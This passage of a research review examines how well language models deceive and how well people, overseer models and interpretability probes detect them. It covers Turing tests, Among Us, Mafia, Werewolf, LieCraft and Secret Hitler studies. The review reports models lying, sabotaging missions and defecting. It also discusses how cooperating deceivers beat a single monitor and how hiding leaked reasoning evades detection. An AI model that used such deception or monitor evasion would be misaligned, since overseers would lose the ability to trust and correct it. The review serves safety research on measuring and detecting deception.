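| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |

ELIZA scored 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o. Some judges chose it because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

The persona added 37 points to GPT-4.5's score and 18 to LLaMa's, while switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 with short instructions added only 15. Most of the 52-point difference between GPT-4o without a persona and GPT-4.5 with one therefore came from the prompt, though comparing only those two results could suggest that a new ability had appeared between the releases. In a two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a person 77% of the time.

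A trend in these scores is therefore informative only if researchers control the prompt. They can use the same prompt for every model, though this can favour the model it was written for, as Dragon may have favoured GPT-4. Or they can spend equal effort finding the best prompt for each model, which gives a better estimate of what each can do. If they instead use better prompts every year, models will seem to improve faster than they do.

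A scammer can give a model a persona, and in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy" to prompt models to pass as human. An AI that decided on its own to deceive someone would have to work out how to seem human without that help. The short instructions match that case more closely, and when GPT-4.5 had them, students picked out the real person 72% of the time.

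### Longer conversations and newer models

Jones and Bergen repeated the three-party test with 15-minute conversations instead of five-minute ones, and participants exchanged nearly three times as many messages. Judges still chose LLaMa with a persona over the real person in 56% of games, and GPT-5 with the same persona in 59%. They chose ELIZA in only 17%, which indicates that they were paying attention.

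LLaMa had scored 65% in the five-minute games with participants from the same recruitment service. The extra time may have helped judges a little, but a difference of that size could be chance. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and scored well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 had reached with participants from that service. So a newer release does not always score higher, although the longer conversations or a persona that suited GPT-5 less well could explain the drop.

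Conversations were longer still in a Finnish test from May 2026. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than models had done in English, because models have much less Finnish text to learn from. In each of 36 games, a judge sent written questions to a person and the model and saw their answers side by side. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, though judges typically asked only around five questions.

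Judges assessed 178 pairs of answers and were right in 37% of cases, wrong in 39% and undecided in 24%. Of their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Guessing would produce this result, but the sample is small. Even judges who were normally right 65% of the time would do this badly in somewhat less than one test in ten. The researchers told the model to match the length of the person's answer, which removed one possible clue.

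Segersven and Henttonen got the persona from ChatGPT by describing the experiment and asking for a suitable prompt. It suggested a Finn aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly on a phone, forgot details and avoided tidy arguments. The model could therefore describe a convincing persona, whereas GPT-4.5 had not managed to adopt one from short instructions alone. But nobody had asked GPT-4.5 to plan a persona first, so the difference may reflect that extra step more than any progress between the two models.

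In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 models in three-minute group chats of four and asked everyone to pick out the humans. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people.

None of these judges were experts like those who recognised AI-written articles almost perfectly in Russell and colleagues' study. The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. In the 2023 public test, judges did better if they knew more about language models or had played more games, but in Jones and Bergen's later tests, neither knowledge of language models nor regular use of chatbots consistently helped. Participants in the three-party test were not told after each round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn.

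Shared knowledge may be more useful. Students were better than online participants at telling GPT-4.5 and LLaMa from a fellow student, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A good expert judge might therefore know the subject, the habits of chatbots, or both. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology as judges, and giving judges money and feedback.

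### Good and bad questions

Judges often relied on clues that models can easily imitate. In "Human or Not?", players who commented on their partner's spelling recognised bots 54.7% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Many had probably seen a mistake and assumed only a person would make it. Players recognised bots that used vulgar language 52.1% of the time. In the Finnish test, judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person in 23 assessments. Two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided.

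Personal questions did not help much in "Human or Not?" because the bots had invented life stories. Players did better when they asked their partner to do something an AI would normally refuse (64.9%) or discussed geopolitical conflicts (68%). In the three-party test, judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions. It isn't clear that these tactics caused the better results, since more skilful judges may have been more likely to try them.

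Ignorance was another good clue that a partner was human. One judge in the three-party test correctly chose a partner who "didn't know something that any AI should know". To hide this difference, a model has to pretend not to know things, which Dragon instructed it to do, at least for maths and foreign languages.

Questions that help judges identify an AI can become less effective over time. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% across all games. In the three-party test that followed, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective approaches. Publishing the clues that reveal an AI can also help developers train later models not to show them. *HAL* (2026) takes transcripts of 557 three-party games, extracts the features that distinguish people from models, and uses them to make a model seem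 more human.

### Speech is harder to fake

AI was still much easier to recognise in spoken conversation in 2025. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including those of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds. By September 2025, 397 listeners had made 2,968 judgements of these and other recordings, and they were right about 73% of the time. They mistook the nine systems for people between 7% and 31% of the time, while they correctly identified real speakers as people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

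The systems mostly gave sensible answers and remembered what the other speaker had said. Their voices gave them away, because they spoke with too regular a rhythm and rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly took a breath. Listeners with the most experience with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those with the least.

AI judges did worse than people. Nine general-purpose models averaged 45%, below chance, and the best reached 63%. Researchers have found the opposite with articles, where software can recognise AI writing much better than most people can.

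The listeners heard only recordings, so they could not ask their own questions. Li and colleagues also removed conversations in which a system said it was an AI, and evened out the pauses between speakers. Someone on a live call might therefore have recognised these systems more often, though newer systems may be harder to recognise.

### How quickly detection failed

For decades, people could reliably recognise chatbots in text. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges, ran from 1990 to 2020, and no program passed. In 2014, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 33% of the judges at another contest.

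Language models went from detectable to successful deception in about two years, a span of two or three major OpenAI releases. In 2023, Jones and Bergen's best GPT-3.5 prompt fooled judges in only 20% of games. By 2025, two models with personas fooled judges at least 50% of the time in the harder three-party format. In other three-party tests that Jones and Bergen cite, judges had identified older models more than 90% of the time.

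The models' ability may have improved less, and earlier, than their test results did. GPT-3.5 reached 50% in the two-party test of 2024 with a better prompt, only months after judges in Zhang and colleagues' small test had identified it every time. Some of the models whose clumsy attempts judges caught in 2023 could therefore already have done much better with different instructions.

In September 2025, people could still usually recognise AI speech, about half a year after GPT-4.5 had been judged human more often than real people in text conversations. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, so that generation of speech systems had remained detectable for at least 16 months. At that time, someone unsure about an online stranger would probably have learned more from a phone call than from another hour of chat.

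## Ratings of deception and detection in the game Among Us

*Among Us* is a hidden-role video game set on a spaceship. Most players are crewmates, and a secret minority are impostors who try to kill the crewmates without getting caught and must mislead them to win. The game suits research on deception because the computer records where everyone went, so researchers can check any alibi.

In the text version of *Among Us* built by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), five language models play as crewmates and two as impostors. Each model reads a description of its room and what it has seen there, writes out its reasoning, and picks an action from a list. Crewmates walk from room to room doing tasks, such as fixing wiring. Impostors can pretend to do tasks, kill a crewmate in the same room, or slip away through vents that only they can use. When someone reports a body or presses the emergency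 button, the survivors meet, talk for three rounds and vote on whom to throw out.

Crewmates win if they finish their tasks or vote out both impostors. Impostors win if they kill enough crewmates or if the crewmates haven't won after 50 steps. Because the rules require impostors to mislead the others, the game measures skill at deception rather than propensity to deceive.

### An early version with one killer

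The first evidence of a trend came from *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), a simpler game in which a few players locked in a house have to find a key while one of them tries to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote on whom to banish. The table shows how often the survivors banished the killer, with each figure based on 50 or 100 games.

| Innocent players | Ada as the killer | Curie as the killer | GPT-3.5 as the killer | GPT-4 as the killer |
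|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared each pair of killers against the same innocent players. The more advanced killer escaped banishment more often in 18 of 24 comparisons. On average, the innocents banished 36% of the more advanced killers and 51% of the less advanced ones.

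Nearly all of this improvement came between the GPT-3 models and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the two GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, in all 16 comparisons between them. In the other eight comparisons, between Ada and Curie or between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the more advanced model did better only twice.

The newer models were also better at catching killers. Averaged over all four models as killer, Ada and Curie banished the killer in about a third of games or slightly less, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in more than half. There was no steady trend when the same model played every role. The innocents then banished the killer in 32% of games with Ada, 56% with Curie, 43% with GPT-3.5 and 26% with GPT-4, the lowest rate of the four.

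O'Gara also tested whether the killers' lies worked by running some games without discussion. With Curie in every role, players who had seen the murder voted for the killer 82% of the time without a discussion and 70% of the time after one. They already knew who the killer was, so talking could only mislead them. But discussion also let witnesses tell the other players what they had seen, and overall Curie's killer was banished in 55% of games with discussion, compared with 33% without. GPT-3.5's witnesses voted correctly every time, with or without discussion.

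### Two ratings for each model

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso wanted a measure with no maximum score, so that it would still be useful as models improved. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. The rating system predicts an impostor's chance of winning from the gap between its rating, R_i, and the average rating of the crewmates, R_c:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400)).

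If the ratings are equal, the impostor has a 50% chance of winning. With a 200-point lead it is expected to win about 76% of the time, and with a 400-point lead about 91%. After each game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the predicted chance of winning. An impostor with a 200-point lead therefore gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

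Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games of Among Us with players drawn at random from 18 models, including o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model starts with a rating of 1,500. It receives a deception rating based on its games as an impostor and a separate detection rating based on its games as a crewmate.

Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning had much higher deception ratings than the others, but were no better at detection than smaller, older models. Among models released between early 2024 and spring 2025, deception ratings rose over time and detection ratings did not. The published charts give no exact figures, but the axes of the chart comparing the two ratings span about 300 points for deception and about 150 for detection. The higher-rated player is expected to win 85% of the time with a 300-point lead and 70% with a 150-point lead.

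If this pattern continued, models would get steadily worse at catching others of their own generation. Suppose the first generation is evenly matched, and each later one gains 100 points at deception and none at detection. Impostors would win 50% of games in the first generation, 64% in the second, 76% in the third and 85% in the fourth. The window could close within a few releases for observers of the same generation as the deceiver. A developer who used the newest model to check another copy of that model would gain nothing over using an older one, which might be easier to trust.

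However, the difference between the ratings may partly reflect team size. An impostor has one teammate and a crewmate has four, so one good player has less influence on whether the crewmates win. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 200 points better than everyone else at both roles. As an impostor, it raises its team's average by 100 points, enough to win 64% of games. As a crewmate, it raises the average by only 40 points, enough to win 56%. Its detection rating would rise less than its deception rating, even though the model is equally good at both. The smaller effect would also make improvements in detection over time harder to see.

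The later study *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each team to a single model. It had 12 models play *Among Us* inside the building game Minecraft, with six crewmates and two impostors. The models received images of their surroundings as well as text descriptions. Each model played against every other as both crewmates and impostors, for a total of 1,152 games. Models that won often as impostors also tended to win often as crewmates (r = 0.71), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newer models improve only at deception.

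Size alone does not seem to explain success either. *Among Them* (Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues, 2025) compared the smaller and larger versions of four model families from 2024 over 640 games and found no difference in win rate (p = 0.991). The best impostor was Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller of the two Anthropic models tested, which won 51% of its games in that role.

### What a win can hide

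All these ratings count wins, and an impostor can win without deceiving anyone. It might kill two crewmates when nobody else is around and never have to explain itself. Ratings also depend on the rules, since an impostor that does nothing until time runs out wins in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version but loses in Idziejczak and colleagues' version. In the latter, GPT-4o spent 76% of its turns as an impostor pretending to do tasks, and its games often ran out of time. The same cautious play would have earned it a better deception rating under Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's rule.

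Crewmates can also win without detecting the impostors. In a preliminary experiment of 192 games by Ahn and colleagues, the crewmates won 98 games by finishing their tasks and only seven by voting out the impostors. A detection rating based on those games would mostly measure how quickly the models finished their tasks.

Changing the software around a model can affect win rates as much as changing the model. In games where GPT-4.1-mini played both sides, Ahn and colleagues changed how the crewmates stored memories and made plans. The impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%, equivalent to a loss of about 260 Elo points. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 47% of its games as an impostor and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, won 71%, a gain of about 175 points.

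The best impostors in Minecraft also relied heavily on behaviour. Among the models that Ahn and colleagues examined closely, the three most successful faked a task about 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the three least successful. Someone who read only what the players said in meetings would miss this form of deception. Other approaches could also succeed, as Kimi K2.5 won 67% of its games with more emphasis on false statements.

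Outright lies may be rare in weaker models. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2 played every character. They used another model to classify deceptive remarks and found that 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or evasive statements, and only 2.2% were false. Equivocation was also the most common category among crewmates, who had nothing to hide, so the classifier probably counted some ordinary vagueness as deception. No type of deception predicted who won.

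### Asking the players what they believe

One way to avoid these problems is to measure whether a lie changes anyone's mind. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a version of the game that pauses twice in every meeting, before anyone speaks and just before the vote, for every player to give the probability that each of the others is an impostor. Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 8,718 games.

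An impostor's deception score is the average drop in the crewmates' suspicion of it during a meeting. If their average suspicion falls from 40% to 30%, the score is 0.10. If it rises from 40% to 52%, the score is −0.12. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared difference between a player's probabilities and the truth, so a player who is certain and right about everyone scores 1.

When different models played against each other, those that won more as crewmates usually had higher detection scores (r = 0.81). Win-based ratings for impostors were only weakly related to deception scores (r = 0.22, with an error range that includes zero) and more closely related to a score that combined kills and survival (r = 0.47). Two other rating systems gave similar results, so the weak correlation with deception was not specific to Elo. A developer who used wins to track deception could mistake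 better timing or hiding for better lying.

When each model played against itself, all 21 models had negative deception scores. On average, crewmates became more suspicious of an impostor during a meeting, by 0.5 to 17 percentage points depending on the model. Larger open models had better detection scores than small ones but worse deception scores, whereas Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had found the opposite pattern.

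Reasoning had the same effect in the three models that Mirakhor tested both with and without it.

| Model playing itself | Detection score, without → with reasoning | Rise in suspicion of impostors, without → with reasoning | Games won by impostors, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 → 0.85 | 3 → 12 points | 25% → 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.85 → 0.86 | 8 → 12 points | 20% → 25% |
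| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.81 → 0.82 | 4 → 6 points | 25% → 27% |

In all three cases, the crewmates detected impostors better and became more suspicious during meetings. Both sides were reasoning, so the impostors may have lied as well as before, or better, to crewmates who were harder to fool. The window depends more on the balance between deception and detection than on either skill alone. Reasoning shifted that balance toward the detectors, though it had no consistent effect on win rates.

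These results do not prove that the impostors' lies failed. Suspicion of a guilty player should rise during a meeting, because witnesses report what they saw and innocent players clear each other. If suspicion would have risen from 40% to 70% had the impostor stayed silent, but rose only to 52% because it lied, the lies worked even though the score is −0.12. A better test would compare meetings in which the impostor speaks with otherwise identical meetings in which it doesn't. O'Gara's games without discussion come closest among these studies, but in those games the innocent players couldn't speak either.

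Mirakhor's software also helped both impostors and crewmates. It offered impostors three ready-made lies to choose from and made them rewrite statements that gave them away. It also checked players' claims against the record of the game and marked some claims as lies for the listeners. This check is somewhat like giving a user the log of what a coding agent actually read. Without it, crewmates would probably catch fewer impostors.

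Even with this help, detection was far from perfect. A crewmate who knew only the number of impostors and suspected everyone equally at the start would score about 0.81 or 0.84 in games with one impostor, depending on the number of players. The models averaged 0.87 and 0.88 in those games. With two impostors, the same strategy would score 0.76 or 0.78, and the models averaged 0.75 and 0.78. Impostors won about 7% of games when they played alone, but 35% or 54% in pairs. A single overseer model that usually catches one deceptive agent may therefore do much worse against two that cooperate.

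None of these tournaments includes Fable 5.2 or any other model from the autumn of 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models, as impostors, still make other models of their generation more suspicious by the end of a meeting.

### Looking inside the impostor

The crewmates in these games can judge other players only by what they say and do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether a model's internal activity reveals its deception. They trained activation probes on Phi-4, an open model, using examples unrelated to the game, such as prewritten answers to factual questions, each with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then ran the probes on games of *Among Us*.

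The best of these probes had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.996 for deception, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers used labels from GPT-4o-mini as the correct answers. They counted false statements as lies, and anything meant to mislead as deception, whether or not it was true.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into many features that people can try to label. In Llama 3.3, a feature labelled as promoting honesty distinguished impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. Most of the other eight features tested did little better than guessing, so someone who picked a feature by its label alone could easily have chosen a useless one. Turning the features up or down did not make impostors more honest. The impostors behaved as usual or, with stronger changes, began to produce nonsense.

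The probes could have scored highly by detecting the impostor role rather than deception, because the game tells impostors their role and the labels for deception largely matched it. To test which information mattered, the researchers gave Phi-4 only part of the record at a time. The score for deception was 0.653 with only the chosen actions, most of which were moves or tasks, and rose to 0.948 when the impostor's private reasoning was added.

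The probe still scored 0.984 when the researchers gave Phi-4 only what players had said in meetings, without their reasoning or instructions, so it could not have detected the role from the instructions. But this also means that the players' words contained most of the evidence, so a good enough reader might have caught the impostors without access to their internal activity.

Newer work provides clearer evidence that probes can detect lies that readers cannot identify from the text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a large collection of falsehoods that included games from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of *Among Us*. Two models then gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A reader could not have told the denials apart, but a probe distinguished them with a score of 0.995. The window may therefore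 stay open longer for people who can see a model's internal activity than for those who only read its output. For most commercial models, only the developer and anyone it gives access to can see that activity.

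## Mafia, Werewolf and other hidden-role games

Mafia and Werewolf are two names for much the same party game. A secret minority kills a player each night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. The game has no tasks to finish or vents to escape through, so a killer has to rely on talk much more than an impostor in *Among Us* does. If models are improving faster at deceiving than at detecting deception, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's ratings suggested, these games should show it too, but the results so far are much less clear.

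### Three jobs in a four-player game

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces Mafia to one villager's decision about whom to believe. In this version, called Mini-Mafia, the mafioso has already killed one villager and the detective knows who did it. These two and the last villager exchange two rounds of messages and then vote. The detective names the mafioso, who usually accuses the detective of lying.

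Ten models played 14,000 games. Costa and Vicente gave each model a score for deceiving as the mafioso (m), for disclosing the truth as the detective (d) and for detecting as the villager (v). The mafioso's chance of winning, p, then follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

When v is 0, the villager guesses and the mafioso wins half the time. If the detective is one point better than the mafioso, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. If the mafioso is one point better instead, those figures rise to 73% and 88%. A villager who responds more strongly to the arguments therefore loses more often when the liar argues better. If oversight of AI worked like this, a more attentive judge would help only when honest witnesses were more convincing than liars.

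The formula's typical error was about 9 percentage points on combinations of models that Costa and Vicente had held back for testing. Its largest errors came where it predicted a high chance of winning for the mafioso, so the warning about attentive judges is the least reliable part.

The table shows how often some of the models won in each role. Each figure covers 500 games against the same set of opponents.

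| Model | Won as mafioso | Won as villager | Won as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

Larger models were mostly better liars, but size did not predict which models would catch a liar. Grok 3 Mini, a cheap model, was the best at detecting lies by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than chance and slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-5 Mini was the best in the detective role, largely because it revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games. Llama never revealed what it knew in 70% of its games.

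A lie's success also depended heavily on the other players. As the mafioso, Claude Opus 4.1 won 57 of 100 games when GPT-4.1 Mini played the other two roles, and 15 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini played them.

Costa and Vicente then replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one. The models' new deception scores had a correlation of only 0.5 ± 0.2 with the old ones, so one set accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Rewriting the prompt could easily reverse a small gap between two models.

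### How long the wolves kept their cover

In a 2025 Werewolf round-robin, each pair of the seven models played ten games. One model played two wolves and the other played four villagers, including a seer who secretly learned one player's role each night. The organisers gave each model separate Elo ratings as wolf and as villager. They also counted how often the village voted out a villager.

| Model playing the wolves | Village voted out a villager, day 1 | Day 2 |
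|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS | 14% | 0% |

Random voting on day one would eliminate a villager 60% of the time if the wolves had killed someone overnight, and 67% if they had not. Only GPT-5's wolves survived the vote more often than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's wolves survived about as often, and the other five models' wolves survived less often. The seer's information explains some of the wolves' eliminations, but wolves also gave themselves away.

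In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro wolf said that everyone now knew whom the wolves had attacked, but no ordinary villager could have known this. The GPT-5 villagers noticed at once and voted it out. Kimi K2 made the same mistake in another game and recovered for a while by claiming to be the witch, the one villager who would have known.

The organisers sometimes asked the villagers after each message how willing they were to vote against a particular player. In one such game, two wolves gave nearly identical defences. Their speeches lowered two villagers' willingness to vote against one of the wolves by 2 and 5 points and left a third's unchanged. The villagers' willingness then climbed to around 90%. Like Mirakhor's suspicion scores, these answers show how a lie affected its audience, but one game is far too little evidence to compare models.

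The organisers thought that skill at Werewolf rose in steps as models got larger. With weaker models, both wolves ran for mayor and split their support, while with stronger ones, only one wolf ran and its partner kept quiet. That might be evidence of a jump in skill, but the organisers had sorted the play into a few named levels, which makes even steady growth look like steps.

### When a model can choose not to lie

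Most hidden-role games assign someone to lie, but *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets the players choose. Before each mission, five models secretly decide whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators earn points for helping the mission and for exposing defectors, and defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage it without getting caught. The same rules apply in ten stories, from a fantasy quest to running a hospital. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games.

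Models differed widely in how often they chose to defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 80% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5%. The rate also depended on the story. Qwen2.5 defected 88% of the time in the fantasy quest but only 5% when the players were insurers deciding on claims.

Skill varied less, with defectors succeeding in roughly 20% to 45% of their attempts, depending on the model. Claude succeeded most often, and Gemini was the best at identifying defectors. In general, models that accused more accurately also sabotaged more successfully, much as Ahn and colleagues found when models played *Among Us* in Minecraft. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, by contrast, reported that deception rose while detection stayed flat.

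These figures show why a developer has to measure propensity and skill separately. A model that defects 5% of the time and succeeds in 45% of its attempts will sabotage about 2% of its missions. One that defects 80% of the time and succeeds in 20% of its attempts will sabotage 16%. The second model does more damage, but it also fails publicly in 64% of missions, so people would learn a lot about it. They would learn very little about the first model, which fails publicly in under 3% of missions.

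Olson and colleagues also tested open models after removing their tendency to refuse requests. These models chose to defect more often, especially those in the Gemma and DeepSeek families, but they were worse at achieving their goals. Researchers could use this method to create clumsy deceivers to study, although the mistakes of these models may not resemble those of a model that learned to deceive on its own.

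The choice of role alone is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that all twelve models are willing to act unethically, because the designers made defecting worth more points on average to compensate for its risk. A model could therefore have defected simply to win. Claude mostly cooperated and still ranked first overall.

Players of the card game Coup can also choose whether to lie about which cards they hold. Saba Imran ran 53 games among six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and all six models bluffed at times. But luck strongly affects who wins, and six equally good players would win only about nine games each, so the ranking of the models is not reliable.

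### Are newer releases better liars?

One rough way to look for a trend is to put each developer's releases in order.

| Earlier and later release | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | Mini-Mafia games won as mafioso | 25% → 28% |
| Kimi K2, Kimi K2 0905 | Werewolf rating as wolf | 1168 → 1172 |
| Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | Werewolf rating as wolf | 1134 → 1242 |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 | *LieCraft* overall skill | 25.7 → 23.2 |
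| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | *LieCraft* overall skill | 27.2 → 25.8 |

Skill at deception does not rise steadily from one model version to the next in these games. GPT-5 Mini's gain is small enough to be chance, the two versions of Kimi K2 are practically equal, and the newer model does worse in both *LieCraft* comparisons, though overall skill there includes playing honestly. Only Grok and Gemini clearly improved, with Gemini 3 Flash doing much better as an impostor than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Minecraft games.

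Models released at nearly the same time can differ far more than this. OpenAI released GPT-OSS and GPT-5 within days of each other in August 2025, but the village spared GPT-OSS wolves on day one in 14% of games and GPT-5 wolves in 93%. A chart of deception against release date would therefore depend mostly on which models it included. To find a trend, researchers would have to test each developer's strongest model over several generations, under the same rules and against the same opponents. *Game Arena* (2026) describes an eight-player Werewolf contest with classic rules, which its designers checked for balance between the two sides. A contest like that could provide the necessary data if some older models stayed in it as fixed opponents.

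The newest models in the table date from 2025, so it can't show whether deception has improved in the generations since.

### Are AI liars harder to catch than people?

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o with 28 played by people recruited online. The AI games had ten players, including two mafia, and anyone could speak at any time. GPT-4 Turbo read each game's transcript up to a given day and named two suspects. On average, at least one suspect was mafia 52% of the time in the AI games and 59% in the human games. Both suspects were mafia 8% of the time in the AI games and 13% in the human games.

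Kao and colleagues conclude from this that language models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The human games had slightly fewer players, so guessing would have found at least one mafioso 40% of the time, compared with 38% in the AI games, which accounts for more than a third of the gap. The averages also count the same game up to four times, once for each day. The gap was largest on day one, when the detector found a mafioso in 11 of 35 AI games and 13 of 28 human games, but a difference of that size often arises by chance. On day four the detector did better in the AI games, finding a mafioso in 7 of 9, compared with 5 of 8 human games.

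Even if the gap is real, AI players might be harder to read because their messages contain less useful information, not because they lie well. The AI players wrote nearly 30,000 words per game, while people wrote about 430. Yet after a full day of AI conversation, the detector found a mafioso only 31% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 46% after a few dozen short messages from people. This explanation therefore seems at least partly right, since little of what the AI players wrote distinguished the guilty from the innocent.

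The detector might also have lost track of such long transcripts. Kao and colleagues reject this explanation because the detector became more accurate as it read more days. But later days also bring votes and deaths, which help identify the mafia regardless of what players say. The mafia kill only innocent players, so by day three someone who ruled out the two night victims and guessed among the rest would find a mafioso 46% of the time.

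Another possibility is that the innocent AI players seemed guilty. All ten were copies of GPT-4o, so they probably sounded alike, whereas one nervous person can stand out in a group. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) found something like this in 100 games of Werewolf. After every statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and each listener rated how suspicious it was. Suspicion averaged 53% for wolves and 48% for ordinary villagers, but 61% for the doctor, who is on the villagers' side. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, close to the wolves' 76%, apparently because they counted caution as deception.

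These labels make it hard to tell what the listeners were detecting. Their judgements matched the speakers' labels 52% of the time, whereas calling every statement deceptive would have matched about 70%. Suspicion of wolves rose from 52% to 62% during the game. However, the paper does not name the model that played, and it gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another, so its figures deserve little weight.

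Later work on Werewolf is more careful about what it measures. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which analyses Chinese games between language models, warns that the earlier research behind its measures has not validated them for AI deception. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) builds on *WOLF* but measures how an accusation changes what observers believe about both the accuser and the accused, which is closer to measuring effectiveness than labelling sentences is.

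The clearest sign that saying less can be mistaken for skill at deception comes from Secret Hitler, a game in which a hidden fascist minority tries to pass its policies or get its leader elected chancellor. In *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, Bauer (2025) had five open models each play at least 100 games against rule-based bots. After every round, another model guessed the player's role from its messages and actions. The deception counted as a success if the guess was wrong or "unknown".

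The two reasoning models won most often overall, but they were worse at hiding their roles, and some of their private reasoning leaked into their public messages. The smallest model, Gemma 3 12B, hid its role as well as or better than some larger ones. Since "unknown" counted as success, a player could score well by revealing nothing, without making anyone believe anything false.

A leak of this kind has little to do with skill at lying. A developer could fix it with a small software change, and a model that had been easy to catch would suddenly become hard to catch without having improved. People who had relied on the leaks would lose their window for detecting deception.

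Bauer's win rates are less informative. One reasoning model won 97% of its games as Hitler and experienced people won 55% of theirs, but the people were playing against other people. Llama 3.3 70B won 33% of its games as an ordinary fascist in one experiment and 55% in the baseline of another, which suggests that the results for single roles are noisy. Researchers could better test whether AI liars are harder to catch than human ones by putting both into the same games, with the same innocent players and judges.

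### Lies that the labels missed

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, used a scripted version of Secret Hitler to test tools for reading a model's internal activity. The model receives a made-up record of six rounds in which it is the secret fascist leader. The other players then ask which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth.

All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials per model ranged from two to 30, so this shows that the situation can lead models to lie, but not how often they do. All six models tested on a version with snails and slugs as the teams also lied.

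The researchers then looked at sparse autoencoder features that another AI had labelled automatically. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while a Gemma model lied. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

Much of the difference between this result and the near-perfect probe scores in *Among Us* comes from the tools. Researchers train a probe on examples of honest and dishonest answers, so it learns whatever separates the two. An automatic label is a guess about what a feature responds to, and a feature labelled "deception" may respond to text about deception but not to the model's own deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's labelled features mostly failed as well, so the two studies' findings are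 more similar than their headline results suggest.

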